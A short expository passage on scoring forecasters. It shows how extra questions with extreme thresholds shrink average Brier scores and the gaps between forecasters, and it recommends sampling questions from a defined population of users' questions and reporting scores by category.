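There is no clear way to count questions. Someone interested in next month's inflation could ask whether it will exceed 2%, 2.1%, 2.2% and so on. Suppose a forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.20 on ten reasonable questions, and a tester adds 90 with thresholds so extreme that the forecaster scores almost zero on each. The average falls to about 0.02, although the forecaster is no better. If two forecasters both score zero on the extra questions, the difference between their averages also shrinks to a tenth of its size.

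A developer can still choose a population of questions for a particular purpose, such as those a company's planners asked last year, with near-duplicates counted once. Testing the forecaster on a random sample of these questions would measure how well it would have served the planners. Their questions will change from year to year, so the developer would need to update the sample regularly. A developer with no particular users in mind can publish scores by category so that readers can apply their own weights.
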